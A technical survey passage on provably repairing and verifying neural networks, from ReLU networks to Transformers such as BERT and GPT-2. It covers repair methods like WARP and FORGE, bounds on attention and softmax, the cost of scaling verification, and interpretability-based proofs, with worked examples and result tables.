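Repairing a hidden layer is hard because changing a weight changes the values that pass through the ReLUs and can also switch ReLUs on or off. Each switch changes the formula for the output, and finding a repair within even one layer is NP-hard.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by giving the network two copies of its weights. The "activation channel" keeps the original weights and decides which ReLUs are on. The "value channel" follows those decisions but uses its own weights to calculate the output. At first the copies are identical, so the network behaves as before. The repair then changes one layer of the value channel. For an input x, the new output is exactly

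N'(x) = N(x) + J(x)·Δ,

where Δ lists the weight changes and J(x) gives the effect of each on the output. Requirements on the output become linear inequalities in Δ, so a linear program either finds the smallest repair or proves that the layer has none. For smooth activation functions, the value channel uses the tangent to the function at the activation channel's value, which keeps the formula exact.

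On the two-input network, keeping both corners gives the same first-layer weights as before, 0.75 and ±1.25, but the repaired network behaves differently near the corners. At (1, 0.99), the original y2 is 0.01, so both ReLUs are on and the output is 1.5·x1 = 1.5. At (1, 1), the original y2 is 0, so the second ReLU is off and the output jumps to 2. The repair therefore preserves the value at the corner but not right beside it. An ordinary ReLU network can't jump like this. With the same weights, it outputs 1.9875 at (1, 0.99).

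The method can also guarantee a property for a whole region of inputs. Changing the value channel doesn't move the boundaries between the regions where the network is linear, and a linear function on a flat-sided region is largest at a corner. The four activation patterns of the two-input network divide the input box into four triangles. To enforce "f is at most 1.5" on the whole box by changing the output weights, the linear program only needs constraints at the triangles' corners. These reduce to 2·v1 ≤ 1.5 and 2·v2 ≤ 1.5, so the smallest repair again lowers both weights to 0.75.

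Sotoudeh and Thakur tested both versions:

| Network | Parameters | Guaranteed inputs | Accuracy lost elsewhere | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, photographs | 727,626 | 752 images | 5.3 points | 8.5 minutes |
| Digit classifier | 88,010 | 100 lines from a clear digit to a foggy one | 2.4 points | 11 minutes |
| ACAS Xu | 13,350 | 10 flat slices of the input space | None on 5,466 points | 21 seconds |

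SqueezeNet had classified only 18.6% of the 752 images correctly. Fine-tuning also corrected them all, but it took over an hour and lowered accuracy on other images by at least 13.4 points. Provable repair succeeded in seven of the ten layers tried, proved that no repair existed in two, and ran out of time on the remaining one. Its loss of 5.3 points is for the best layer, which was chosen using the same roughly 500 images used to measure the loss, so the loss may be slightly larger on new images.

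For the digit classifier, fine-tuning was arguably the better choice if a guarantee wasn't needed. The provable repair raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 42.9 points. Fine-tuning raised it by 60.0 points in under two seconds and lost 3.2 points on clear digits. But with a different learning rate, fine-tuning gained only 37.7 points on foggy digits and lost 31.4 on clear ones.

The guarantee for the ACAS Xu repair covered only a small part of the region where the safety property should hold. That region has five input dimensions, but the method for listing linear regions worked in at most two on networks of this size, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten two-dimensional slices. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples outside those slices, but 290 remained, so the network still violated the property.

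### Keeping the architecture

A network with two channels needs special software and can take up to twice as much computation to run. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) presents REASSURE, which also changes the architecture. It adds a small patch network that acts around the linear region containing the faulty input, which limits side effects elsewhere.

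The method in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) changes only the weights, so the repaired network runs on the same software as before. It guarantees the repair at every point of a region that the developer describes by its corners. Tao and colleagues found that their tool was more efficient than REASSURE and the two-channel method on image classifiers and ACAS Xu, and that its repairs generalised better. Describing a region by its corners works well for a line or a triangle, but not for a box around an MNIST image, which has 2^784 corners.

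*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) lets the developer describe the region with inequalities instead. The tool computes output bounds as functions of the new weights, then requires those bounds to satisfy the specification. This is similar to certified training, except that the bounds are strict requirements rather than part of a loss. Tao and Thakur used the tool to enforce local robustness in image classifiers and in sentiment classifiers based on the language model BERT. As in certified training, a loose bound can force a larger change to the weights than the property needs.

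The method in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) guarantees the right label only for the images in the repair set. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) applies strict constraints to Llama 3 and Qwen 3, two families of language models. These constraints control how much the model's output depends on parts of its input, so they don't guarantee that the output is correct.

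### Repairing a text classifier

In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repaired BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT on two tasks, judging a sentence's sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The failures were sentences altered to mislead the classifier. The last layer of a two-label classifier has few weights to adjust, so WARP changes the layer before it, a 768-by-768 weight matrix.

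The aim is to raise each failure's margin, which is the score of the right label minus the highest other score. An activation function follows the repaired layer, so the margin isn't linear in the weights. WARP therefore uses a first-order (linear) approximation of the margin near the current weights. It then solves a quadratic program that minimises the squared size of the weight change, with target margins of 1.0 for failures and 0.3 for successes to be kept. WARP measures the failures' true margins at the new weights and repeats the process from there until every failure's margin reaches 1.0.

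The guarantee for the failures comes from this final measurement, so it doesn't depend on the approximation. The program enforces only approximate margins for the successes, so Hsu and colleagues measured the true margins afterwards. On the sentiment task, the margin fell just short of 0.3 for 2 of 800 sentences with DistilBERT and 14 of 800 with BERT, but every sentence kept its label.

| Model and task | Failures repaired | Successes kept | Accuracy on new altered sentences | Other correct answers lost |
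|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, sentiment | 108 of 108 | 800 of 800 | 22.3% to 69.0% | 8.6% |
| BERT, sentiment | 105 of 105 | 800 of 800 | 23.2% to 64.7% | 7.3% |
| DistilBERT, inference | 47 of 47 | 200 of 200 | 37.4% to 44.1% | 16.2% |
| BERT, inference | 50 of 50 | 200 of 200 | 39.3% to 47.9% | 13.8% |

The last column counts unlisted examples that the model classified correctly just before the repair and wrongly afterwards. If WARP first fine-tunes the model briefly to prepare it for repair, the comparison starts from the fine-tuned model.

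Preserving every listed success therefore did not preserve the classifier's behaviour in general. DistilBERT's accuracy on the other sentiment examples rose with the number of listed successes, from 0.8% with none to 52.9% with 50, 91.4% with 800 and 95.8% with 2,400. But the longest list also made the repair generalise less well, lowering accuracy on new altered sentences to 64.3%.

WARP also certifies a radius around each repaired sentence within which the label can't change. The radius applies to the numbers entering the repaired layer, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of edited words. The certificate is sound, but it covers few of the attacks that matter. For DistilBERT on the sentiment task, the median distance from a new altered sentence to the nearest repaired one was 36.9 times the certified radius.

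### Repairing generated text

A prompt for a text-generating model has no single right answer, so the developer first has to decide what the repair should achieve. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses toxic text about people of different genders. It generates a continuation of a prompt, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and uses a toxicity classifier to find where the text first becomes toxic. It then identifies the token most responsible for the toxicity and tries 30 replacements. The highest-scoring replacement that the classifier accepts becomes the target of the repair.

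One version of FORGE then changes the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. No activation function follows this layer, so the constraints are exactly linear. The target must score at least 0.1 higher than the selected toxic alternatives, and the model's top-scoring tokens at protected positions in other texts must still score higher than their competitors. If a model uses the same matrix for its output layer and input embeddings, as GPT-2 normally does, the linear constraints are exact only if the output layer gets its own copy.

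Correcting one token can make a later part of the text toxic, so FORGE regenerates the full continuation and rejects the change if toxicity has risen by more than 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. This check doesn't guarantee harmless text, because FORGE allows up to 15 changes per prompt and toxicity could rise by 0.3 in total without breaking the rule. In the GPT-2 experiment, nine prompts needed repair, and all nine ended below the toxicity threshold of 0.1 at every point in the text.

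The guarantee covers only the repaired prompts and assumes that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Many deployed models instead sample tokens according to their probabilities. A score difference of 0.1 makes the target only about 10.5% more likely than a toxic alternative, so the model could still choose the toxic one often. The full-text check applies only to the prompt under repair. For earlier prompts, FORGE protects only the token choices at recorded positions, so a developer should regenerate all the texts after the last repair.

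Hsu and colleagues tested the method on 1,886 other prompts, using GPT-2 and four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The output-layer version cut average toxicity by 70.9% to 90.1%. It also raised perplexity, which increases as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, by 6.3% to 20.4%. The toxicity reductions are good evidence that the repairs generalise, but they were measured with the same kind of automatic score that guided the repairs. Human ratings would help show whether the text improved or the repairs exploited errors in the classifier.

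### Model editing and accumulated damage

Model editing changes what a language model has learned without proof that the model will give the new answer. ROME and MEMIT, two widely used methods, treat a feed-forward layer as a memory in which the input activations are the key and the output is the stored value. They calculate a small weight change that makes the key for a fact produce a new value.

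AlphaEdit adds protection for other keys by allowing changes only in directions that those keys don't use. In the output layer of the two-input network, the key for (1, 1) is the pair of ReLU outputs (2, 0). Protecting it allows only v2 to change, as in the repair by hand. Protecting the key for (1, -1) as well leaves nothing to change. The keys from a large collection of text use almost every direction to some extent, so AlphaEdit treats rarely used directions as free, which makes its protection only approximate.

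Even a single edit can have side effects. Gu and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with their own method, ASTRA, which calculates one joint correction for all the wrong tokens in an answer. They used three code models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. The models solved 20.1% of the tasks on average without repair, 38.7% after AlphaEdit and 66.7% after ASTRA. They also measured how closely the models' code matched reference solutions on unrelated problems. The match fell by 1.4%, 4.8% and 10.8% on the three models after one AlphaEdit repair, and by 0.1%, 2.0% and 4.1% after ASTRA. The smallest model had the largest drop under both methods.

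These experiments restored the original weights after each repair, so they don't measure how damage accumulates. Gu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which many edits, made one after another or all at once, weakened models' general abilities. Their own results suggest that one cause is interference between edits, which lowered the share of tasks solved by 34.2 points when ASTRA corrected the wrong tokens one by one instead of jointly.

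Guarantees on listed inputs don't prevent this damage. As the number of failures WARP repaired in DistilBERT grew from 10 to 108, the model's accuracy on other sentiment examples fell from 97.9% to 91.4%. FORGE made 16 successive changes to GPT-2's output layer, which raised perplexity by 7.4%. A version of FORGE based on AlphaEdit raised it by only 3.1%, but 16 changes are too few to predict the effect of hundreds.

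### Auditing a repaired model

A repaired model has different weights, so an auditor can't assume that proofs about the old model still hold. The auditor should rerun every listed failure and success on the deployed version, then test new examples of the same failure and ordinary inputs from neither list. For ordinary inputs, the most useful figure is the share of previously correct answers that are now wrong, because corrected answers can offset new errors in the average accuracy.

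If the developer plans further repairs, the auditor should ask for the same measurements on the original model and after each batch of repairs. Small losses can add up even when every batch looks acceptable compared with the one before. Keeping the original weights and a record of each change lets the developer undo a batch that does too much damage.

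## Verifying Transformers

Most of the verifiers described so far rely on the fact that a ReLU network is linear once its activation pattern is fixed. Transformers lack this property because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, exponentiate the results and divide each exponential by their sum. A verifier needs a relaxation for each of these operations, and each relaxation loses some precision.

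### Where the bounds become loose

A Transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token. In an attention head, the token being updated supplies a query q, and every token j that the head can draw on supplies a key k_j and a value v_j. These are all weighted sums, which linear bounds and zonotopes handle exactly. The head then computes

s_j = q·k_j / √d (the scores)
a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + ... + exp(s_n)) (the attention weights)
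output = a_1·v_1 + ... + a_n·v_n,

where q·k_j multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and d is the number of entries. The step from scores to weights is softmax. A model has many heads in each layer, and a small feed-forward network follows them.

The scores cause the first difficulty, because q and k_j can both change with the input. The two-input network shows what goes wrong. Its sums are y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 - x2, so

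y1·y2 = x1² - x2²,

which lies between -1 and 1. Intervals place y1 and y2 in [-2, 2] and their product in [-4, 4]. A product of 4 would need y1 = y2 = 2, but y1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1), where y2 is 0.

Softmax also requires exponentials and a division. For two scores between -1 and 1, the exponentials lie between 0.37 and 2.72, and their sum lies between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing the first range by the second places each weight between 0.07 and 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1. The equivalent formula for the first weight, 1/(1 + exp(s_2 - s_1)), contains each score only once, so interval arithmetic gives the correct range, 0.12 to 0.88. But separate ranges for the weights still don't capture that they add up to 1. If the two values being weighted are both 5, the output is always 5, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 1.2 to 8.8.

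Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Take a token with just two numbers, 3 and 1, each of which may change by up to 0.5. Before the scale and shift, the larger number always becomes 1, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, because its distance from the mean equals the standard deviation. Both lie between 0.5 and 1.5. Interval arithmetic bounds the two separately and ignores that they are equal, so it gives a range of 1/3 to 3. If the lower bound on the standard deviation is close to zero, the range becomes very large.

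### From linear bounds to branching

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) extended linear bounds to self-attention in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. If y1 lies in [l1, u1] and y2 in [l2, u2], two planes enclose their product:

y1·y2 ≥ l2·y1 + l1·y2 - l1·l2
y1·y2 ≤ u2·y1 + l1·y2 - l1·u2.

The lower bound holds because (y1 - l1)(y2 - l2) is never negative, and the upper bound holds because (y1 - l1)(u2 - y2) is never negative. Both bounds are linear, so the verifier can trace them back to the input as it does for a ReLU.

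*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which uses zonotopes. Multiplying two zonotope expressions produces terms such as ε1·ε2 and ε1², which a zonotope can't represent, so a transfer function has to replace them with a constant and new noise symbols. For example, in the product (ε1 + ε2)(ε1 - ε2), the ε1·ε2 terms cancel to leave ε1² - ε2². Both squares lie between 0 and 1, so the product lies between -1 and 1, which is the exact range. Bounding all four terms separately is faster but gives a range of -3 to 3.

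The size of the input set determines how well each method does:

| Method | y1·y2 for x1, x2 in [-1, 1] | y1·y2 for x1 in [0.9, 1.1], x2 in [-0.1, 0.1] |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | -4 to 4 | 0.64 to 1.44 |
| The two planes above | -8 to 8 | 0.80 to 1.28 |
| Zonotope, with cancellation | -1 to 1 | 0.79 to 1.21 |
| True range | -1 to 1 | 0.80 to 1.21 |

The planes are worse than intervals on the large box. They are much better on the small one because the error of a plane depends on the product of the two widths.

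Later work concentrated on softmax. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023), Wei, Wu and colleagues derived curved bounds for it, which can follow the function more closely than planes. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found the tightest bound that score intervals alone allow. For fixed values, the largest output occurs when the keys with the highest values have their highest scores and all other keys have their lowest. The verifier therefore sorts the keys by value and tries each place to draw the line. With values 3, 1 and 0 and scores between -1 and 1, it gets:

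| Keys given the highest score | Output |
|---|---|
| None, or all three | 1.33 |
| The key with value 3 | 2.47 |
| The keys with values 3 and 1 | 1.87 |

The exact maximum is 2.47. Bounding each weight separately would give an upper bound of 3.15, which is more than the largest value. On small attention models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the method certified significantly more than existing relaxations. It matched or beat α-CROWN and branch and bound with a fraction of their computation. Improving on it requires information that score intervals leave out, such as how a key's score and value change together.

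A verifier can also split a problem into cases. GenBaB, from *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) by Shi, Jin and colleagues, extends branch and bound beyond ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN includes it. For example, between -1 and 1, the straight line joining the ends of the exponential's graph lies up to 0.56 above the curve. Splitting the range at 0 reduces the largest error to 0.21, and splitting at 0.2 reduces it to 0.15, so the choice of splitting point matters. One split makes a ReLU exactly linear in each part, but no finite number of splits does this for an exponential. Branching can still prove properties that hold by some margin.

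### The vision Transformer benchmark

VNN-COMP shows what these methods achieve on a complete Transformer. Its benchmark has two image classifiers for CIFAR-10, which cut each image into square patches and treat each patch as a token:

| | Trained on attacks | Trained on attacks and interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 59.78% | 62.21% |

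The models have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, according to Ladner and colleagues. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. In a finished model, batch normalisation uses a mean and standard deviation recorded during training, so it is linear and can be analysed without losing precision. A proof about these models therefore doesn't have to handle layer normalisation, one of the hard operations in a language model.

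Each specification lets every colour value change by up to 1/255 of its range, and the verifier has 100 seconds. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 specifications. This is not its success rate on ordinary images, because the designers had removed images that a simple linear-bound method could easily verify and images on which an attack succeeded. The 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues describes the test the same way, so it did not become more ambitious between the two contests.

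Some of the contest's image generators also contain Transformers, but they have only five inputs, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

### Why one attention head is already hard

When a verifier fails to certify a Transformer, an auditor can't tell whether the model is fragile or the verifier's bound is loose. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) examines this problem for a single attention head. The tokens may vary within given sets, and the task is to find the head's largest output along a chosen direction. That direction could come from a probe or measure how much the head favours one next token over another.

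The problem is easy if the query is fixed, because each score then depends on only one varying token. To test whether the output can exceed a number λ, a solver checks whether

exp(s_1)·(h_1 - λ) + ... + exp(s_n)·(h_n - λ)

can be positive, where h_j is the value of token j along the chosen direction. Each term involves a different token, so the solver can maximise the terms one at a time and add the results. It then searches for the λ at which the total is zero.

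Suppose softmax attention is applied to two tokens. One is fixed, with score 0 and value 0, and the other has score x and value 1 - x, for x between -1 and 1. The output exceeds λ exactly when exp(x)(1 - x - λ) - λ is positive. For λ between 0 and 1, this expression is largest at x = -λ, where it equals exp(-λ) - λ. That is positive for λ = 0.5, negative for λ = 0.6, and zero at about 0.567, which is the maximum output. Bounding the attention weight and the value separately gives a looser bound of 1.46, because the weight is largest at x = 1 and the value is largest at x = -1.

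If the query varies too, it affects every score at once, so the terms no longer separate. Ataei proved that the problem is then NP-hard, even with fixed values and only two tokens in boxes, one of them supplying the query. The proof uses the maximum-cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Ataei builds a head whose largest possible score reveals the size of the best cut.

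| What may vary | Finding the exact worst case |
|---|---|
| Scores in intervals, with fixed values | Fast, by sorting |
| Tokens in boxes or ellipsoids, with a fixed query | Efficient |
| Tokens chosen from lists, including the query's | Efficient |
| Two tokens in boxes, one supplying the query | NP-hard |

An approximate answer can be just as hard to guarantee. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always get within 0.5% of the output's range, even for heads whose score varies by only 1.12 to 2. The difficulty comes from multiplying a varying query by a varying key. Softmax alone, by contrast, is easy to handle once the scores have independent intervals. As with ReLU networks, this is a worst-case result, and particular heads may be much easier.

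The result for lists is encouraging for text, where someone might replace each word with one of several synonyms. The solver tries every candidate for the query's token and solves a fixed-query problem for each. With 20 tokens and 10 candidates each, it solves 10 problems instead of checking 10^20 combinations. But this works only if the choices are independent, as they are in the first layer. In later layers, each token's numbers depend on the words chosen at other positions.

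### Testing the heads of GPT-2 small

For a varying query, Ataei bounds the output with a conic program, a kind of convex optimisation problem. The program has separate variables for products such as "attention weight times change in the token", with constraints that tie these products to their factors. This preserves some of the link between a key's weight and its value. The gap between the bound and the true maximum shrinks roughly with the square of the permitted change.

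The experiments covered all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on five short prompts. The normalised tokens entering a head could move in any direction by a small percentage of their size. The table gives the median gap as a multiple of the output's full range of movement, for heads drawing on five tokens:

| Query | Permitted change | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
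| Fixed | 0.2% | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.0039 |
| Fixed | 2% | 0.255 | 0.199 | 0.048 |
| Varying | 0.1% | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.0093 |
| Varying | 1% | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

The new bound was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. With a varying query and a change of 1%, CROWN's bound overshot by more than twice the distance that the output can move. Plain intervals were too loose to be useful, with median gaps of 5.7 to 19 times that distance. Ataei measured the gaps against exact maxima for fixed queries but against the largest output that a search could find for varying ones, so the true gaps for varying queries may be slightly smaller.

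The conic program is much slower than CROWN. With a varying query, it took a median of 22 seconds per case, while CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds. The median rose to 115 seconds with 9 tokens and 382 seconds with 13. Ataei proposes a smaller version whose size grows only linearly with the number of tokens, but has not measured how much precision it loses.

Linear bounds are loose because CROWN relaxes one operation at a time, so it adds up worst cases that can't all happen together. Suppose 768 numbers, as many as GPT-2 small uses for one token, can change by amounts whose squares add up to at most 1. A method that bounds each square separately has to allow each one to reach 1, so its bound on the sum is 768. Layer normalisation computes a similar sum when it calculates the variance, but it subtracts the mean first, which makes the overestimate a factor of 767.

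Adjusting the slopes doesn't remove this error. Even 500 rounds of optimisation changed α-CROWN's median disadvantage by less than 0.1%. Ataei also examined blocks of GPT-2, each made up of an attention layer and a feed-forward network, after subtracting the linear part of their response. The theory predicted that CROWN would overestimate what remained by a median factor of 140, and at the smaller perturbations its actual bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times looser than predicted. These factors don't apply to the whole output, because the linear part dominates when the perturbation is small.

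### From one head to a whole model

Tight bounds on single heads leave most of the model unverified. In the experiments, the set of inputs to each head was specified directly. In a complete model, earlier layers determine that set, so a verifier would first have to bound everything those layers can produce from the permitted prompts. If those bounds are loose, the verifier must consider a larger set of inputs to the next head.

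Bounds on individual heads are also hard to combine. Each of the twelve heads in a layer can have a certified maximum, but the sum of those maxima may be higher than any input can produce. A head's output also affects the answer indirectly, through feed-forward networks and later heads. Ataei's measure of a head's direct effect on a token's score excludes these indirect routes and treats the scale of the final normalisation as fixed.

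A perturbation that moves a token's internal numbers by 1% also doesn't correspond to a particular edit to the text, and replacing a word usually moves them much further. An auditor could use the exact fixed-query method to check how much one important head can change a probe's score. The result would be evidence about that mechanism, but it wouldn't guarantee anything about what the model writes.

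### Memory and precision are separate limits

An auditor who runs out of memory might try adding processors. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of dividing the work between two graphics processors, and their results distinguish memory limits from precision limits.

Dividing only the stored weights among processors cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on networks with wide layers. The bounds did not change, because the processors assemble each full matrix just before using it and then do the same arithmetic. Dividing the coefficients as well saved more memory, but it introduced intervals, which shifted the upper bounds on a six-layer digit classifier by 750. Dividing only the weights does not tighten CROWN's bounds when they are too loose on a single processor.

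The memory saving also disappeared once branch and bound began. α,β-CROWN stores adjustable slopes for every neuron in every open case, and these can take far more space than the weights. When the verifier handled 4,096 cases at once for the same digit classifier, the slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes and the weights about 1.5 megabytes. Dividing the weights saved no memory and added about 4 megabytes of overhead.

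Vorobyov and Ilyushin also ran the two-layer vision Transformer from VNN-COMP. Its weights occupy 0.3 megabytes, but the run used up to 1,020 megabytes of memory on each processor, about 3,400 times as much. It examined only 78 cases. They conclude that dividing the slopes between processors is the most important next step.

### What a model with billions of parameters would need

A rough calculation shows what linear bounds would require for a modern language model. A Transformer with 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and feed-forward layers four times as wide has about 6.4 billion parameters, which fill 26 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it passes 4.1 million numbers from each layer to the next.

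A complete table of coefficients linking the numbers at one layer to those at another would have 1.7 × 10^13 entries and take up 67 terabytes. The verifier can instead work through 1,000 rows at a time, using about 16 gigabytes for each batch, which makes memory manageable if the auditor accepts a longer run.

The verifier also has to bound every quantity that enters a product, softmax, normalisation or activation function. There are roughly 1.7 billion of these, and each needs an upper and a lower bound traced back through half of the model on average. At two operations per weight per token, the total is about 2 × 10^22 operations. One processor doing 10^14 operations per second would take about seven years, and 1,000 such processors would take less than three days. This estimate covers one prompt without any splitting, and leaves out communication and the operations needed for attention.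 The computation would be very expensive, but a large laboratory could afford it.

The result would probably still be useless, because errors multiply from layer to layer. If each of the 32 layers made the range of possible values just 10% wider than necessary, the final range would be 21 times too wide. If each layer doubled the range, it would be about 4 billion times too wide. These rates are illustrative, and the actual rate depends on the model and the size of the input set. A tiny set keeps the errors small, but it may contain no text other than the original prompt.

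More hardware would also allow more splitting, but the number of cases can double with every split. A thousand times as many processors would then allow only about ten more levels of splits, in a model with more than a billion quantities to choose from. Tighter relaxations that treat several operations together would help more. Researchers are working on these, and Duong, Le and Nguyen's *ZonoGPT* (2026) is intended to provide an abstract domain for large GPT models. Models designed for verification would also help more. Ataei points out that the constant governing a head's gap is explicit and differentiable almost everywhere, so a developer could include it in the training loss.

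Before a full run, an auditor can bound the first two layers, then the first four, then the first eight, and compare each result with the values that several thousand permitted inputs produce. If the gap between the bounds and the sampled values grows by a similar factor each time, the auditor can extrapolate to the last layer to see whether the final bound could be useful. If it couldn't, the money is better spent on a smaller input set, a smaller model or a search for counterexamples.

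## Replacing a network with a smaller description

An auditor who can't verify a large network directly can analyse a simpler replacement and prove how much it differs from the original. Program analysts do this when they check an abstract model that omits most of a program's detail. They do something similar when they read decompiled code, a readable reconstruction of a compiled program, but their conclusions then depend on how faithful the reconstruction is.

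The two-input network has a convenient description of this kind:

f = x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|).

This holds because ReLU(y) equals (y + |y|)/2, and |x1 + x2| + |x1 - x2| is twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|. Each term in the formula is at most 1, so f is at most 2. The proof uses no relaxations or case splits.

Trained networks rarely match a short formula exactly. But if a simpler function g stays within δ of the network f on every permitted input, proving that g is at most 2.5 - δ also proves that f is at most 2.5. The difficult part is usually proving that δ bounds the difference on every permitted input, not just on a set of examples.

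### Merging neurons

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, shrink a ReLU network by merging neurons in a way that can raise its output but never lower it. If the merged network's output never exceeds a limit, neither does the original's.

A neuron may raise the output through one connection and lower it through another, so the method first splits each hidden neuron into up to four copies. Each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and increasing its value either never lowers the output or never raises it. Copies in the same layer can merge if their outgoing weights have the same sign and they affect the output in the same direction. When copies that raise the output merge, the new neuron takes the largest of their weights for each incoming connection and the sum of their weights for each outgoing one. For copies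 that lower the output, it takes the smallest weight for each incoming connection and still sums the outgoing weights.

Both ReLUs in the two-input network raise f, so they can merge. The rule assumes that incoming values are never negative, as is the case after a ReLU, so x2 has to become p - n, where p = ReLU(x2) and n = ReLU(-x2):

y1 = x1 + p - n
y2 = x1 - p + n

The sign of x1 doesn't matter because x1 has the same weight in both neurons. Taking the larger weight each time gives x1 + p + n, which is x1 + |x2|, so the merged network computes 2·ReLU(x1 + |x2|). At (1, 1) this is 4, above the limit of 2.5, but f(1, 1) is 2, so the counterexample is spurious. The method then splits a merged neuron that contributed to the overestimate and runs the verifier again. One split restores the original network here, but in a larger network many neurons can stay merged.

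This loop is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement and comes from model checking, a branch of program verification. The loop always ends if the underlying verifier does, because enough splits restore the original network.

Elboher and colleagues added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of 20 hours per query. Each network has 310 neurons, counting inputs and outputs. The median times cover only queries that both versions solved:

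| Queries | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with merging | Median time, Marabou alone | Median time, with merging | Average final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 collision-avoidance properties | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s | 385 neurons |
| 900 robustness properties | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s | 104 neurons |

Merging made the typical query much faster, but it left 88 more queries unsolved on the robustness properties. On the collision-avoidance properties, the final networks were easier to verify than the originals even though they were larger, because the initial splitting had added neurons. The speed-ups are relative to the 2019 version of Marabou, and today's leading verifiers can handle the standard ACAS Xu checks without merging.

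One later version, *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022), also deletes neurons and restores them when necessary. These methods are hard to apply to Transformers because the merging rules need each neuron to push the output in one fixed direction, and attention multiplies values whose signs can change.

### Interpretability as a source of proofs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the algorithms that trained networks have learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses it to shorten proofs about 151 small Transformers. Each model has one attention head and no feed-forward network, and its task is to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

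The models all use roughly the same algorithm. The head gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in value, and then copies the number that gets the most. Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into calculations on the weights, each of which provably gives a lower bound on accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in its calculation:

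| What the proof examines | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Pairs of numbers, assuming the worst about smaller ones | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Attention averages its inputs, so a model that is right on certain simple sequences made from the numbers in a longer mixture must be right on the mixture too. The proof in the second row uses this fact, which makes it about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. Shortening it by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by a further 25 points. The bounds also tended to be tighter for models that more closely followed the algorithm they were thought to use, so proofs can be used to test explanations of how a model works.

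These guarantees cover every possible input, which is rare for a language-style model. But they concern average accuracy, so they don't show which sequences a model fails on.

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product is very simple, with a main component about 620 times as large as the next. A short proof would simplify each matrix separately, bound what is left over, and assume that the leftovers combine in the worst possible way. This makes the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the true error. For example, 100 errors of 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but without information about the signs, a proof must allow for 10. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

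Other researchers have used proofs to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn operations resembling addition, and its explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier ones. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock, and gave a formal account of the ReLU layer, which earlier explanations had left as a black box.

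### Replacing layers with readable features

People had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a second network that describes activations in many layers with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof bounds the error layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error,

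where K limits how much the layer can amplify a difference. Much of the new error arises because features interact inside a neuron instead of acting separately. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the bound is informative for a single feed-forward layer but vacuous for the whole model.

A change to the crosscoder's training reduced these interactions. After the change, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, up from 10%. The researchers measured this on 10,000 tokens, so it is evidence that shorter proofs may be possible, but it is not a proof for all text.

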